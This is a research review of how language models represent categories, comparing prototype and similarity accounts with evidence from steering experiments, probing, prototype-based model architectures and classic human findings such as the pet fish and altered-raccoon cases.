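In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used true and false statements as their categories and studied the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They moved hidden states from the centre of one category to the centre of the other, but not beyond it.

The researchers first looked for the hidden states that affect the answer. One prompt ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a matching prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They copied one hidden state at a time from the true version into the false one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Hidden states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, had a large effect, so they pushed those.

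They took each direction from one set of statements, such as statements about cities, and tested it on another, such as statements about the meanings of Spanish words. To score a push, they took the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE", averaged over the statements, and measured how much of the gap between false and true statements the push closed. Suppose this difference averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. A push that raises the false statements' average to 0.4 covers 1.2 of the 1.6 between them, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means it made the model treat false statements just like true ones, or the reverse.

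These are the scores for directions from statements about cities and their negations:

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class centres | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted to pairs of opposite statements, without labels | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

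All three methods were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its effect on the model. The class centres' advantage was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, and when the directions came from cities alone, without the negations, the logistic probe did slightly better on average.

Equally accurate directions can have different effects. For example, suppose the centres of false and true statements are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a statement's topic moves its hidden state along (1, 1). An accurate probe would subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of topic. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it raised the probe's own score by as much as moving from the false centre to the true one. Here, the push is (2, 0) for the class centres and (1, −1) for the probe.

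Both pushes raise the first number minus the second by 2, so they would have the same effect if the model also subtracted the numbers. If it used only the first number, the push between the centres would have twice the effect. The results therefore suggest that the 13-billion-parameter model doesn't extract truth in the way the logistic probe does. Some of the gap comes from the lengths of the pushes, since (1, −1) has a length of only about 1.4. If the pushes were equally long, the ratio in this example would be 1.4 instead of 2.

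It is also unclear which category the push changed, because the line between two centres includes every average difference between the classes. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from the centres of probable and improbable text that made no factual claims. It was worse than chance at classifying truth on some datasets, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so a push towards plausibility could have changed the answers. When "not" is added, true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so repeating the pushes on negated statements would help separate truth from plausibility.

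### Changing what the label words carry

Researchers can interfere with the vectors that summarise the examples in a prompt. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one labelled example per class and blocked each example's label word from attending to any earlier words, so it could not receive information from the text it labelled. Doing this in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Doing it in the last five layers, or to random words instead of label words, had little effect.

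They then removed the examples and kept only some of their hidden states or words. The table shows how often the models gave the same label as with the full prompt, averaged over four datasets:

| What remained of the examples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of label words and formatting | 79% | 89% |
| Hidden states of random words and formatting (best of 20 sets) | 58% | 71% |
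| The label words and formatting as plain text | 51% | 53% |

"Formatting" means words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Without the hidden states of these words, the models tended to produce common words like "the" instead of a label. The last row has the same label words as the first, but with no example text before them. The gap between the two rows therefore shows that the label words' hidden states carry information from the examples, and that this information affects the answer.

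Changing how strongly the model attends to each label word also changes its answers. Wang and colleagues used four extra examples per class to fit a multiplier for each class in each attention head, which raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 52% to 69%. Gao and Gao's more recent interventions on Qwen3 4B support the same two-step process, in which label words first collect information about each example's class and later layers use it.

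The label words' hidden states could be prototypes, but with one example per class, a prototype and an exemplar are the same thing. The stored information might also be only the example's class, as Gao and Gao's replacements suggest. The later layers compare the new text with a key vector at each label word. On a dataset of question types, the two classes with the closest keys were the ones GPT-2 XL confused most, which fits a similarity rule. This is a correlation, and a better test would be to move one of the keys and see whether the confusions change with it.

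### Penguins, bees and the properties of birds

Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people who learn a new fact about birds are more willing to apply it to robins than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. He suggested that people may be judging similarity instead of looking up what belongs to the category. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) looked for the same pattern in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models, for example, whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The word is invented, so the models couldn't recall the answer.

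Half of the 4,032 questions were about things outside the category. For one set of questions, the researchers measured similarity with vectors fitted to people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. A category's vector was the average of its members' vectors, so the researchers were measuring similarity to the category's centre. By this measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), and a model that relied on similarity alone would extend the property to bees before penguins.

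The models gave the answer that membership requires on 79% to 85% of these questions. Their probability of answering "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68). Part of this correlation may come from membership itself, since a category's members tend to be closer to its average than most nonmembers are.

Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for the directions in the hidden state that encode whether one thing is a kind of another. Their method copies the part of a hidden state along chosen directions from one question into another and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, copying from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the second answer from "no" to "yes". The method learned which directions to copy from 3,000 questions. It worked best at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral-7B. As a control, they also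 searched for directions that made the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". This always worked less well.

In a balanced test, the copied directions produced the answer that matches membership 80% to 85% of the time. The score fell to between 63% and 67% when the researchers used only questions in which membership and similarity disagree, such as those about members that are unlike the category's average and non-members that are close to it. The directions therefore seem to carry both membership and similarity, with membership having more influence. The score would not have fallen if they carried only membership, and it would have been close to 0 if they carried only similarity, because similarity favours the wrong answer to each of these questions. When the researchers measured similarity by how people use the words in text, the score fell by only 3 to 5 points, so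 the result depends on the kind of similarity.

These experiments copy the outcome of the model's judgement, so they can't show how the model reached it. It might compare a penguin with an average bird, retrieve the fact that penguins are birds, or do both. Researchers could test the first possibility by moving the hidden states for "birds" towards those for "seabirds". If the model compares each animal with those states, it should become more likely to extend the property to penguins and less likely to extend it to robins.

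### Categories that training creates

Another way to study causation is to change what a model learns. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree, so that entities on nearby branches shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The names and properties were made-up words, so they could not have appeared elsewhere in the training text.

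One entity, such as "bisder", also had a property that never appeared with its closest relative, "ruper". After training, the models gave this property a higher probability for "ruper" than properties of entities on other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so the shared properties caused the models to generalise within categories.

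The hidden states changed as well. In the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, grouping the eight entities by the similarity of their hidden states recovered the whole tree after the new training but not before. But Sobotka and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the groups could accompany the generalisation without causing it. The smallest categories also had only two members, so "ruper" could have gained the property through its similarity to "bisder", without any summary of the category.

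Given the same amount of new text, larger models memorised the facts faster but generalised less along the tree. The researchers suggest that a model that can store each fact separately has less need to represent what the entities share. Prompts also easily overrode the learned categories. As a prompt listed more properties that grouped the entities differently, two models with one billion parameters came to follow the prompt's grouping.

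### Models with prototypes built in

Designers can also make distance part of how a model classifies. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) added a layer of prototypes to older language models such as BERT and trained each model for a single classification task. The layer inverts the distance from a text's vector to each prototype to get a similarity, and the label depends only on these similarities. Changing a prototype can therefore change the label, and moving a text's vector past a prototype makes it less similar to that prototype. With RoBERTa-large as the base, the classifier was 95.8% accurate on film reviews, and the ordinary version was 95.6% accurate. But several of the experiments used hundreds of prototypes per class rather than one that summarized the whole class.

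PRISM, the design in *Prototype Language Models*, extends the idea to models that generate text. Its prototypes represent recurring contexts, not categories such as "positive review". For example, one is active in phrases like "aims to build a sense of" and favours words such as "purpose" and "belonging". The model predicts each token in four steps:

- It computes the cosine similarity between the last hidden state and every prototype, and sets negative values to zero.
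- It keeps the most similar prototypes, such as 32 out of 16,384, and adds them together, each multiplied by its similarity.
- It subtracts this sum from the hidden state to get a remainder.
- It adds the sum and the remainder together and passes the result to the output layer.

The last two steps cancel out, so the result equals the original hidden state, as *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) notes in an earlier description of the design. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and the active prototype is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.95, so the prototype contributes (0.95, 0) and the remainder is (2.05, 1). If we replace the prototype with (0, 1), it contributes (0, 0.32) and the remainder becomes (3, 0.68). Both pairs add up to (3, 1), so the logits are the same.

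PRISM therefore fails the test of changing the summary while keeping the hidden state fixed, because the remainder offsets any change to the prototypes. Changing them affects the output only if the remainder stays fixed. The prototypes mainly influence the model during training, when extra loss terms pull them and the hidden states towards each other. After training, they break each prediction into parts that people can inspect, but the similarities don't determine which token the model predicts.

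In a small PRISM model trained on TinyStories, the prototypes' part of the hidden state contains most of what the output layer uses. With the full hidden state, the loss was 1.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% for the correct token. Removing the remainder lowered that probability to about 15%, and removing the prototypes' part lowered it to less than 0.01%. However, the results were almost the same in a version trained without the terms that pull prototypes towards real hidden states. The importance of the prototypes' part therefore doesn't depend on the prototypes resembling anything in the training data.

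The researchers also steered the output while holding the rest of the prediction fixed. They picked 86 prototypes that favoured sexual words and subtracted five times their contributions from the logits. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a 0-to-2 scale, with no loss of text quality. This confirms that the prototypes' directions affect the output, but subtracting a direction that favours certain words makes those words less likely in any language model.

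The researchers also took an ordinary TinyStories model, added 1,024 prototypes after training, and fitted them, along with the output layer, to the model's existing hidden states. The average similarity between a hidden state and its nearest prototype was only about 0.27, compared with 0.87 in a PRISM model trained from scratch, even though the two models predicted text about equally well. At least in this small model, ordinary training didn't make hidden states cluster around a limited set of prototypes.

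The built-in prototypes modestly reduce performance. Averaged over seven benchmarks, PRISM models with 124 to 760 million parameters scored 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points lower than ordinary models trained on the same text. With 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM matched the ordinary model on one collection of web text but scored 47.3% against 49.7% on another. On the second collection, it needed 50 billion tokens of training to match the ordinary model's score after 10 billion. The match on the first collection may be partly due to better settings, because that PRISM model used more prototypes in total and fewer at a time than the smaller ones.

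### A prototype model that imitates another model

A separate prototype model can also learn to reproduce a language model's labels. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents one called ProtoSurE. It splits a text into sentences, turns each sentence into a vector and computes that vector's cosine similarity to a set of prototypes. Fitted weights determine how much each similarity counts for or against a label, and the model picks the label with the highest total. In the paper's example, "The room was spotless" supports a positive label because the sentence is close to a prototype about cleanliness.

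ProtoSurE is trained on the language model's labels rather than human ones. Across four open models and four datasets, it gave the same label as the language model for 89.6% of texts on average. Agreement was 98.6% for Qwen2.5 7B on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama 3.2 3B on encyclopedia descriptions.

High agreement shows that a prototype rule can predict the labels, but not that the language model uses one. Much of the agreement could come from easy texts that almost any rule would label correctly. Agreement on the language model's mistakes would be more informative, but Wei and colleagues don't report it separately.

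Deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE treats as important lowered the open models' confidence in their labels by 0.19 on average, more than deleting the sentences chosen by four other methods. GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell by only 0.005 on hotel reviews. Deleting text can show that a sentence affects the label, but not whether the model compares that sentence with a prototype.

ProtoSurE also takes its sentence vectors from a separate text encoder rather than from the language model, although for open models it uses information about which words influenced the label. Average agreement stayed between 88.8% and 89.5% across the five encoders Wei and colleagues tried. Since the choice of encoder made so little difference, the agreement probably reflects how easy it is to extract sentiment and topic from these texts, rather than a similarity between ProtoSurE's comparisons and anything inside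 the language model.

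## Where does similarity to a prototype fail, in people and in models?

Prototype matching can reproduce most of a model's labels for hotel reviews, but it works less well for phrases such as "pet fish", categories made up for a purpose, animals altered to look like other animals, and categories with strict rules. Defenders of prototype theory can explain most of these cases by adding to the theory things such as background knowledge or hidden features, but much of the explanation then comes from the additions. Language models also give many answers that a fixed prototype wouldn't predict, although small changes of context affect those answers less reliably than they should.

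### The pet fish problem

In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that prototype theory has trouble with combined concepts. People consider a guppy (a tiny aquarium fish) a typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. This conflicts with the usual rule for combining concepts in fuzzy set theory, where membership comes in degrees. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) explains that this rule never rates an item higher for a combination than for either part. *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* (2015) gives the example of a goldfish that rates 0.5 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish.

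Averaging the two prototypes doesn't work either. Suppose animals have three features: fur, living in a home and living in water. The pet prototype is a dog, (1, 1, 0), and the fish prototype is a salmon, (0, 0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A guppy is (0, 1, 1). These are the squared distances:

| | Pet prototype | Fish prototype | Average of the two | Composite (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
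| Dog | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Salmon | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Guppy | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Judged by distance to the average of the two prototypes, a dog is as good a pet fish as a guppy. If we add a fourth feature, being tiny, that only the guppy has, the guppy's distance to the average rises to 1.75 and it becomes the worst pet fish of the three. As with averages of examples, ranking items by squared distance to the average is the same as ranking them by their mean squared distance to the two prototypes. The guppy therefore can't rank higher for having the right features from each prototype.

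Averaging two prototypes also can't produce a feature that both lack. *The Guppy Effect as Interference* (2012) gives the example of talking, which people consider characteristic of pet birds but not of pets or birds.

James Hampton replied that people build a composite prototype by combining features of both concepts and dropping those that conflict. In the example, the composite takes "lives in a home" from the pet and the other two values from the fish, so the guppy matches it exactly. But people need some way to choose which value to take from which concept, and neither prototype contains that information. For pet birds, people presumably also draw on what they know about parrots.

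The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1996 that concepts can't be prototypes. Anyone who has the concepts "pet" and "fish" can form the concept "pet fish", so they reasoned that the meaning of the whole must come from its parts. But the prototype of a pet fish doesn't come from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

A less drastic response is to keep the fuzzy rule but add fitted weights. According to *Contextualizing Concepts using a Mathematical Generalization of the Quantum Formalism*, Storms and colleagues found in 2000 that the weighted rule accounts for a substantial part of the variation in people's typicality ratings for such combinations.

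*Experimental Evidence for Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008) reports that people rate a cuckoo a better member of "bird and pet" than of "pet". This counts against the alternative that people combine definitions. Under strict definitions the result is impossible, because everything that is both a bird and a pet is a pet. It makes more sense if people compare a cuckoo with a composite that includes many features of birds.

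Negated categories are harder to represent with a composite prototype. Things that are not fish include shoes, dogs and thunderstorms, and their average resembles none of them. A prototype theorist can instead say that people compare an item with the fish prototype and answer "not a fish" when the similarity is low. That explains the judgement, but it relies on a rule applied to the fish prototype rather than a prototype of things that are not fish.

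### Combined words in language models

Averaging describes models' vectors better than the guppy example would lead us to expect. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. For each of 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore", they measured the cosine similarity between the compound's vector and the sum of the vectors for its two parts. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so an average would have scored the same as a sum.

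The mean similarity was 0.77 across embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. A linear formula fitted to the vectors reached 0.87. With Mistral's model, the sum did about as well on invented compounds such as "zoodough" as on real ones, so familiarity with the compound can't explain the result.

A similarity of 0.77 still corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, a difference large enough that the compound's vector could encode many features that belong only to the combination. BERT's vectors scored 0.89, but that may mean little, because its vectors for unrelated compounds were often nearly as similar to each other. The test also compares compounds with their parts, so it doesn't show whether the vector for "pet fish" is closer to guppies than to dogs.

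Another way to test combination is to ask whether something still belongs to a noun's category when an adjective is added. A fake watch and a counterfeit dollar bill both look like the real thing, but people usually say that the fake watch is a watch and that the counterfeit bill is not a dollar bill. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, gave models 798 phrases of this type, which people had rated on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these, 180 never appear in a large collection of web text, so the models had probably not memorised those answers.

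Most models did about as well on these new phrases as on common ones. The largest model also did about as well as people when a short description made clear whether the noun applied. For example, a fake crowd may count as a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but probably not if it is made up of painted dummies. Without a description, no model matched the spread of people's ratings on more than 75% of the phrases. The models had trouble with unusual cases such as "homemade cat", which people don't always accept as a cat.

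The models might have handled new phrases by using stored examples of similar ones, as an exemplar theory would suggest. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) presents a program that works this way, rating a phrase like "counterfeit scarf" by looking up people's ratings for up to five similar phrases, such as "counterfeit watch". On new phrases, the program's ratings differed from people's by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), while Llama 3 70B's differed by 0.17.

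The program and Llama also tended to succeed on different phrases. The program's performance on a phrase explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's. However, the program could draw on just 279 phrases, far fewer than Llama's training text contained. The result counts against this particular search for analogies, but a richer comparison with remembered phrases might fit Llama's results better.

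Models can also fail to use information in their hidden states about how concepts combine. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested models on inferences such as whether a red car is a red vehicle (it is) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (it isn't). Linear probes found information about the right answers in every model's hidden states, but the models often answered poorly, and larger or instruction-trained models weren't consistently better.

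Some of those poor answers may have little to do with combining concepts. On the dataset with the elephant example, five of the 12 models had an F1 score of exactly 33.33. A model gets this score by always giving the same answer, if the two possible answers are equally common. A bias towards one answer, like the label biases in sentiment classification, could therefore hide how well a model interprets the phrase.

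### Categories made for a purpose

In 1983, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up to suit a goal, such as things to take out of a burning home. That category might include a child, a passport and a photo album, which have little in common apart from the goal. *La representación de la variación contextual mediante definiciones terminológicas flexibles* (2016) reports that people found it hard to identify such categories from their members without being told the context. The best examples are those that best serve the goal, so an average of the members is a poor guide to typicality.

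Goals can also change which members of an ordinary category seem typical. *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* (2008) points out that a chicken isn't usually a typical bird, but it is in a cooking school, where robins would be unexpected.

Prototype theorists can explain some effects of context, but not all, by letting context change how much each feature matters. Suppose the two features are flying and being served as food, the bird prototype is (1, 0), and a chicken is (0, 1). Giving more weight to food makes the chicken less typical, because it differs from the prototype on that feature. For the chicken to become typical, the prototype has to move towards birds that people eat. For the category of things to save from a burning home, people need a new ideal, such as something irreplaceable and easy to carry, which they can work out from the goal before thinking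 of any members.

No one seems to have published a test of whether language models represent Barsalou's categories by an ideal, an average or something else. Related experiments have tested how much a prompt can change a model's representations of familiar words.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand". They had arranged the words in a hidden grid or ring, without regard to their meanings, and each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

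The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the sequence got longer, the points came to form the hidden grid or ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26.

To measure the change, the researchers added up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

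E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i. Suppose "apple", "orange" and "car" lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and the only neighbours are "apple" and "car". Then E is 100. If "car" moves to 2, E falls to 4. In Llama, E reached its minimum shortly before predictions began to improve rapidly. The improvement also didn't follow the curve calculated for a model that simply copies neighbours it has already seen.

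Days of the week kept more of their usual arrangement. When the researchers put the days in a scrambled ring, the two main directions of variation still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still predicted according to the new order. A distance measure that weights all directions equally would mostly reflect the usual order, even though the model's answers depended on the new one.

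If word vectors can move this far, an average of fruit vectors from one prompt may poorly represent fruit in another. Researchers could compute a new centre for each prompt, but that centre would not be a stored prototype, and the model would have to compute it from the context. A fair test would compute the centre from some members of the category in that prompt and use it to predict the model's answers about other members.

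### Planes with broken engines

A single phrase of context seems to have much less effect. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast", in models with 14 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared how readily the models completed different sentences with the feature. Strong engines should make "fast" more likely, an irrelevant colour should change little, and broken engines should make it less likely. The word "slow", which contradicts the feature, should lower it most. These are the shares of comparisons in which the models gave the expected order:

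| Expected order | Share correct |
|---|---|
| "Airplanes with strong engines" above "airplanes" | 82% in the smallest model, 50% in the largest |
| "Airplanes" at least about as high as "red airplanes" | 71% in the smallest model, 96% in two larger ones |
| "Red airplanes" above "airplanes with broken engines" | 45% to 58% |
| "Airplanes with broken engines" above "slow airplanes" | 10% to 24% |

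Guessing would give about 50%. Larger models therefore kept the usual feature when the context was irrelevant, but they didn't reliably adjust it when the context mattered. A model with a fixed prototype of airplanes that includes "fast" would behave similarly, and so would a model that had only learned that "airplanes" and "fast" often occur together.

The last row is well below chance, so something must have made "fast" score higher after "slow airplanes" than after the phrase about broken engines. Word association is a likely cause, since opposites such as "slow" and "fast" often appear near each other. These were also base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They might do better if asked whether a plane with broken engines is fast.

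To find out where inflexible associations come from, Mun and colleagues trained a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories that included invented categories, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. When the stories only repeated the basic association, the model kept it in 90% of irrelevant contexts but strengthened it in only 3% of contexts where it should have. With stories that showed how the feature depended on context, these figures were 35% and 62%. A mix of all the story types gave the best overall result, 51%, which is still close to guessing.

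### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Even for single concepts, people don't always judge membership by similarity. In 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object that was bigger than a quarter, a US coin about an inch across, but smaller than a pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas, unlike quarters, can be almost any size.

A prototype theorist can explain this by including in the prototype how much members vary and measuring distance relative to that variation, as Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose quarters average 1 inch across with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. A 3-inch object is 2 inches from the average quarter and 9 inches from the average pizza, but it is 200 standard deviations from the quarter and only 3 from the pizza.

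Variation can't explain the results of Frank Keil's experiments, also from 1989. Children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Older children said it was still a raccoon. But when they heard about a coffeepot that someone had turned into a bird feeder, they said it had become a bird feeder.

The prototype could include hidden features, such as an animal's parents and internal organs. If the altered raccoon matches skunks on six visible features and raccoons on one hidden feature, it is still classified as a raccoon as long as the hidden feature counts more than six times as much as each visible one. Giving the same weight to an object's origin would classify the bird feeder as a coffeepot, so people must weight origins differently for animals and tools. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had argued in 1985 that judging similarity requires a theory to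 select the relevant features. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, share countless properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms.

People don't seem to assume that every category has a hidden essence that causes its visible features. Ahn, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Causal essentialism in kinds* that this belief is mostly restricted to categories that people think really exist in the world. It is weaker for categories based on arbitrary criteria, where similarity to a prototype might be enough.

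Language models have given similar answers to Keil's stories. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) includes examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the raccoon stays a raccoon and the coffeepot becomes a bird feeder. One answer calls the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. Keil's experiment is well known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

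Other researchers gave GPT-3 stories that separately varied what a thing is for, what it is made of and what it looks like. Purpose affected its answers most, then material, then appearance. Learning from text therefore seems to be enough for a model to give some features more weight than appearance. But these are older models, and their answers alone don't reveal how they reached them. Researchers could check whether the hidden state at the end of the raccoon story is closer to the centre for skunks or for raccoons. If it were closer to skunks but the model still answered "raccoon", the nearest-centre rule would have failed.

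Han, Ransom and colleagues also tested a subtler departure from similarity. When people learn that flies have some unknown property, they think bees may have it too. Learning that orangutans also have it makes them less confident about bees, although flies and bees are as similar as before. One explanation is that people take the extra example as evidence that the property isn't specific to insects. GPT-4 matched people on most of the other patterns in the study, but not on this one.

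The 1990 similarity-coverage model can explain the human pattern using only similarity. It calculates the strength of an inference by averaging two quantities: the similarity between the bee and the closest example, and how well the examples cover the smallest category that contains everything mentioned. Suppose the similarity between flies and bees is 0.8 and flies' coverage of insects is 0.6, which gives a strength of 0.7. Adding orangutans widens the category to animals, so coverage might fall to 0.3 and strength to 0.55. The model measures coverage by comparing the examples with every member of the category, so it needs more than one prototype. It also requires information about which category to use.

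### Conditions checked in writing

When a category has a rule, people can apply it even if the item is a poor example, as they can with even numbers. A language model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning before it gives a label. If asked whether a march was a protest under a definition that excludes violence, the model could write that the march had hundreds of participants and that some of them smashed windows, then conclude that the march doesn't qualify.

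The model processes the words it has already written along with the report, so its hidden state when it gives the label can depend on its written conclusion as well as on the report. The march may look like a typical protest, but the model can get the right label from the words "doesn't qualify". The last hidden state might then be close to the centre for non-protests only because the reasoning had already settled the answer.

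Written reasoning doesn't always help much. In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to name properties that appear or disappear when concepts combine, such as the redness an apple loses when peeled, and to produce phrases that would have a given new property. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B by between −0.8 and 3.7 points. The models had to produce properties and phrases rather than labels, so the effect on classification could be larger.

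A more specific procedure worked better with GPT-4o. When Song and colleagues had the model first list and filter concepts related to the two words, its scores rose by 3 to 5 points, although Qwen's score for producing new phrases fell slightly. The written text may therefore have helped by bringing in associations rather than by checking conditions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning can be counterproductive, along with an interpretation of it as noisy reasoning influenced by memory and probability.

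Checking a category's conditions can make labels less accurate, because the errors add up. If a category has four conditions and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will recognise only about 81% of the items that meet all four. Comparing items directly with a good prototype could be more accurate if most members are typical, though it would still mislabel members that meet the conditions but look unusual.

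A model may also use similarity within each step. To apply a rule against violence, it has to classify pushing over a fence as violent or not, and it might do so by comparing the act with a prototype of violence. The written reasoning could also justify a label that the model was already likely to give because of similarity.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by editing the model's reasoning. They could leave the report about the march unchanged, replace "some of them smashed windows" with "all of them stayed peaceful" in the reasoning, and have the model choose a label. If the label changes, the written finding affects it. If it changes to "protest" more often for reports that resemble typical protests, similarity probably still plays a part.
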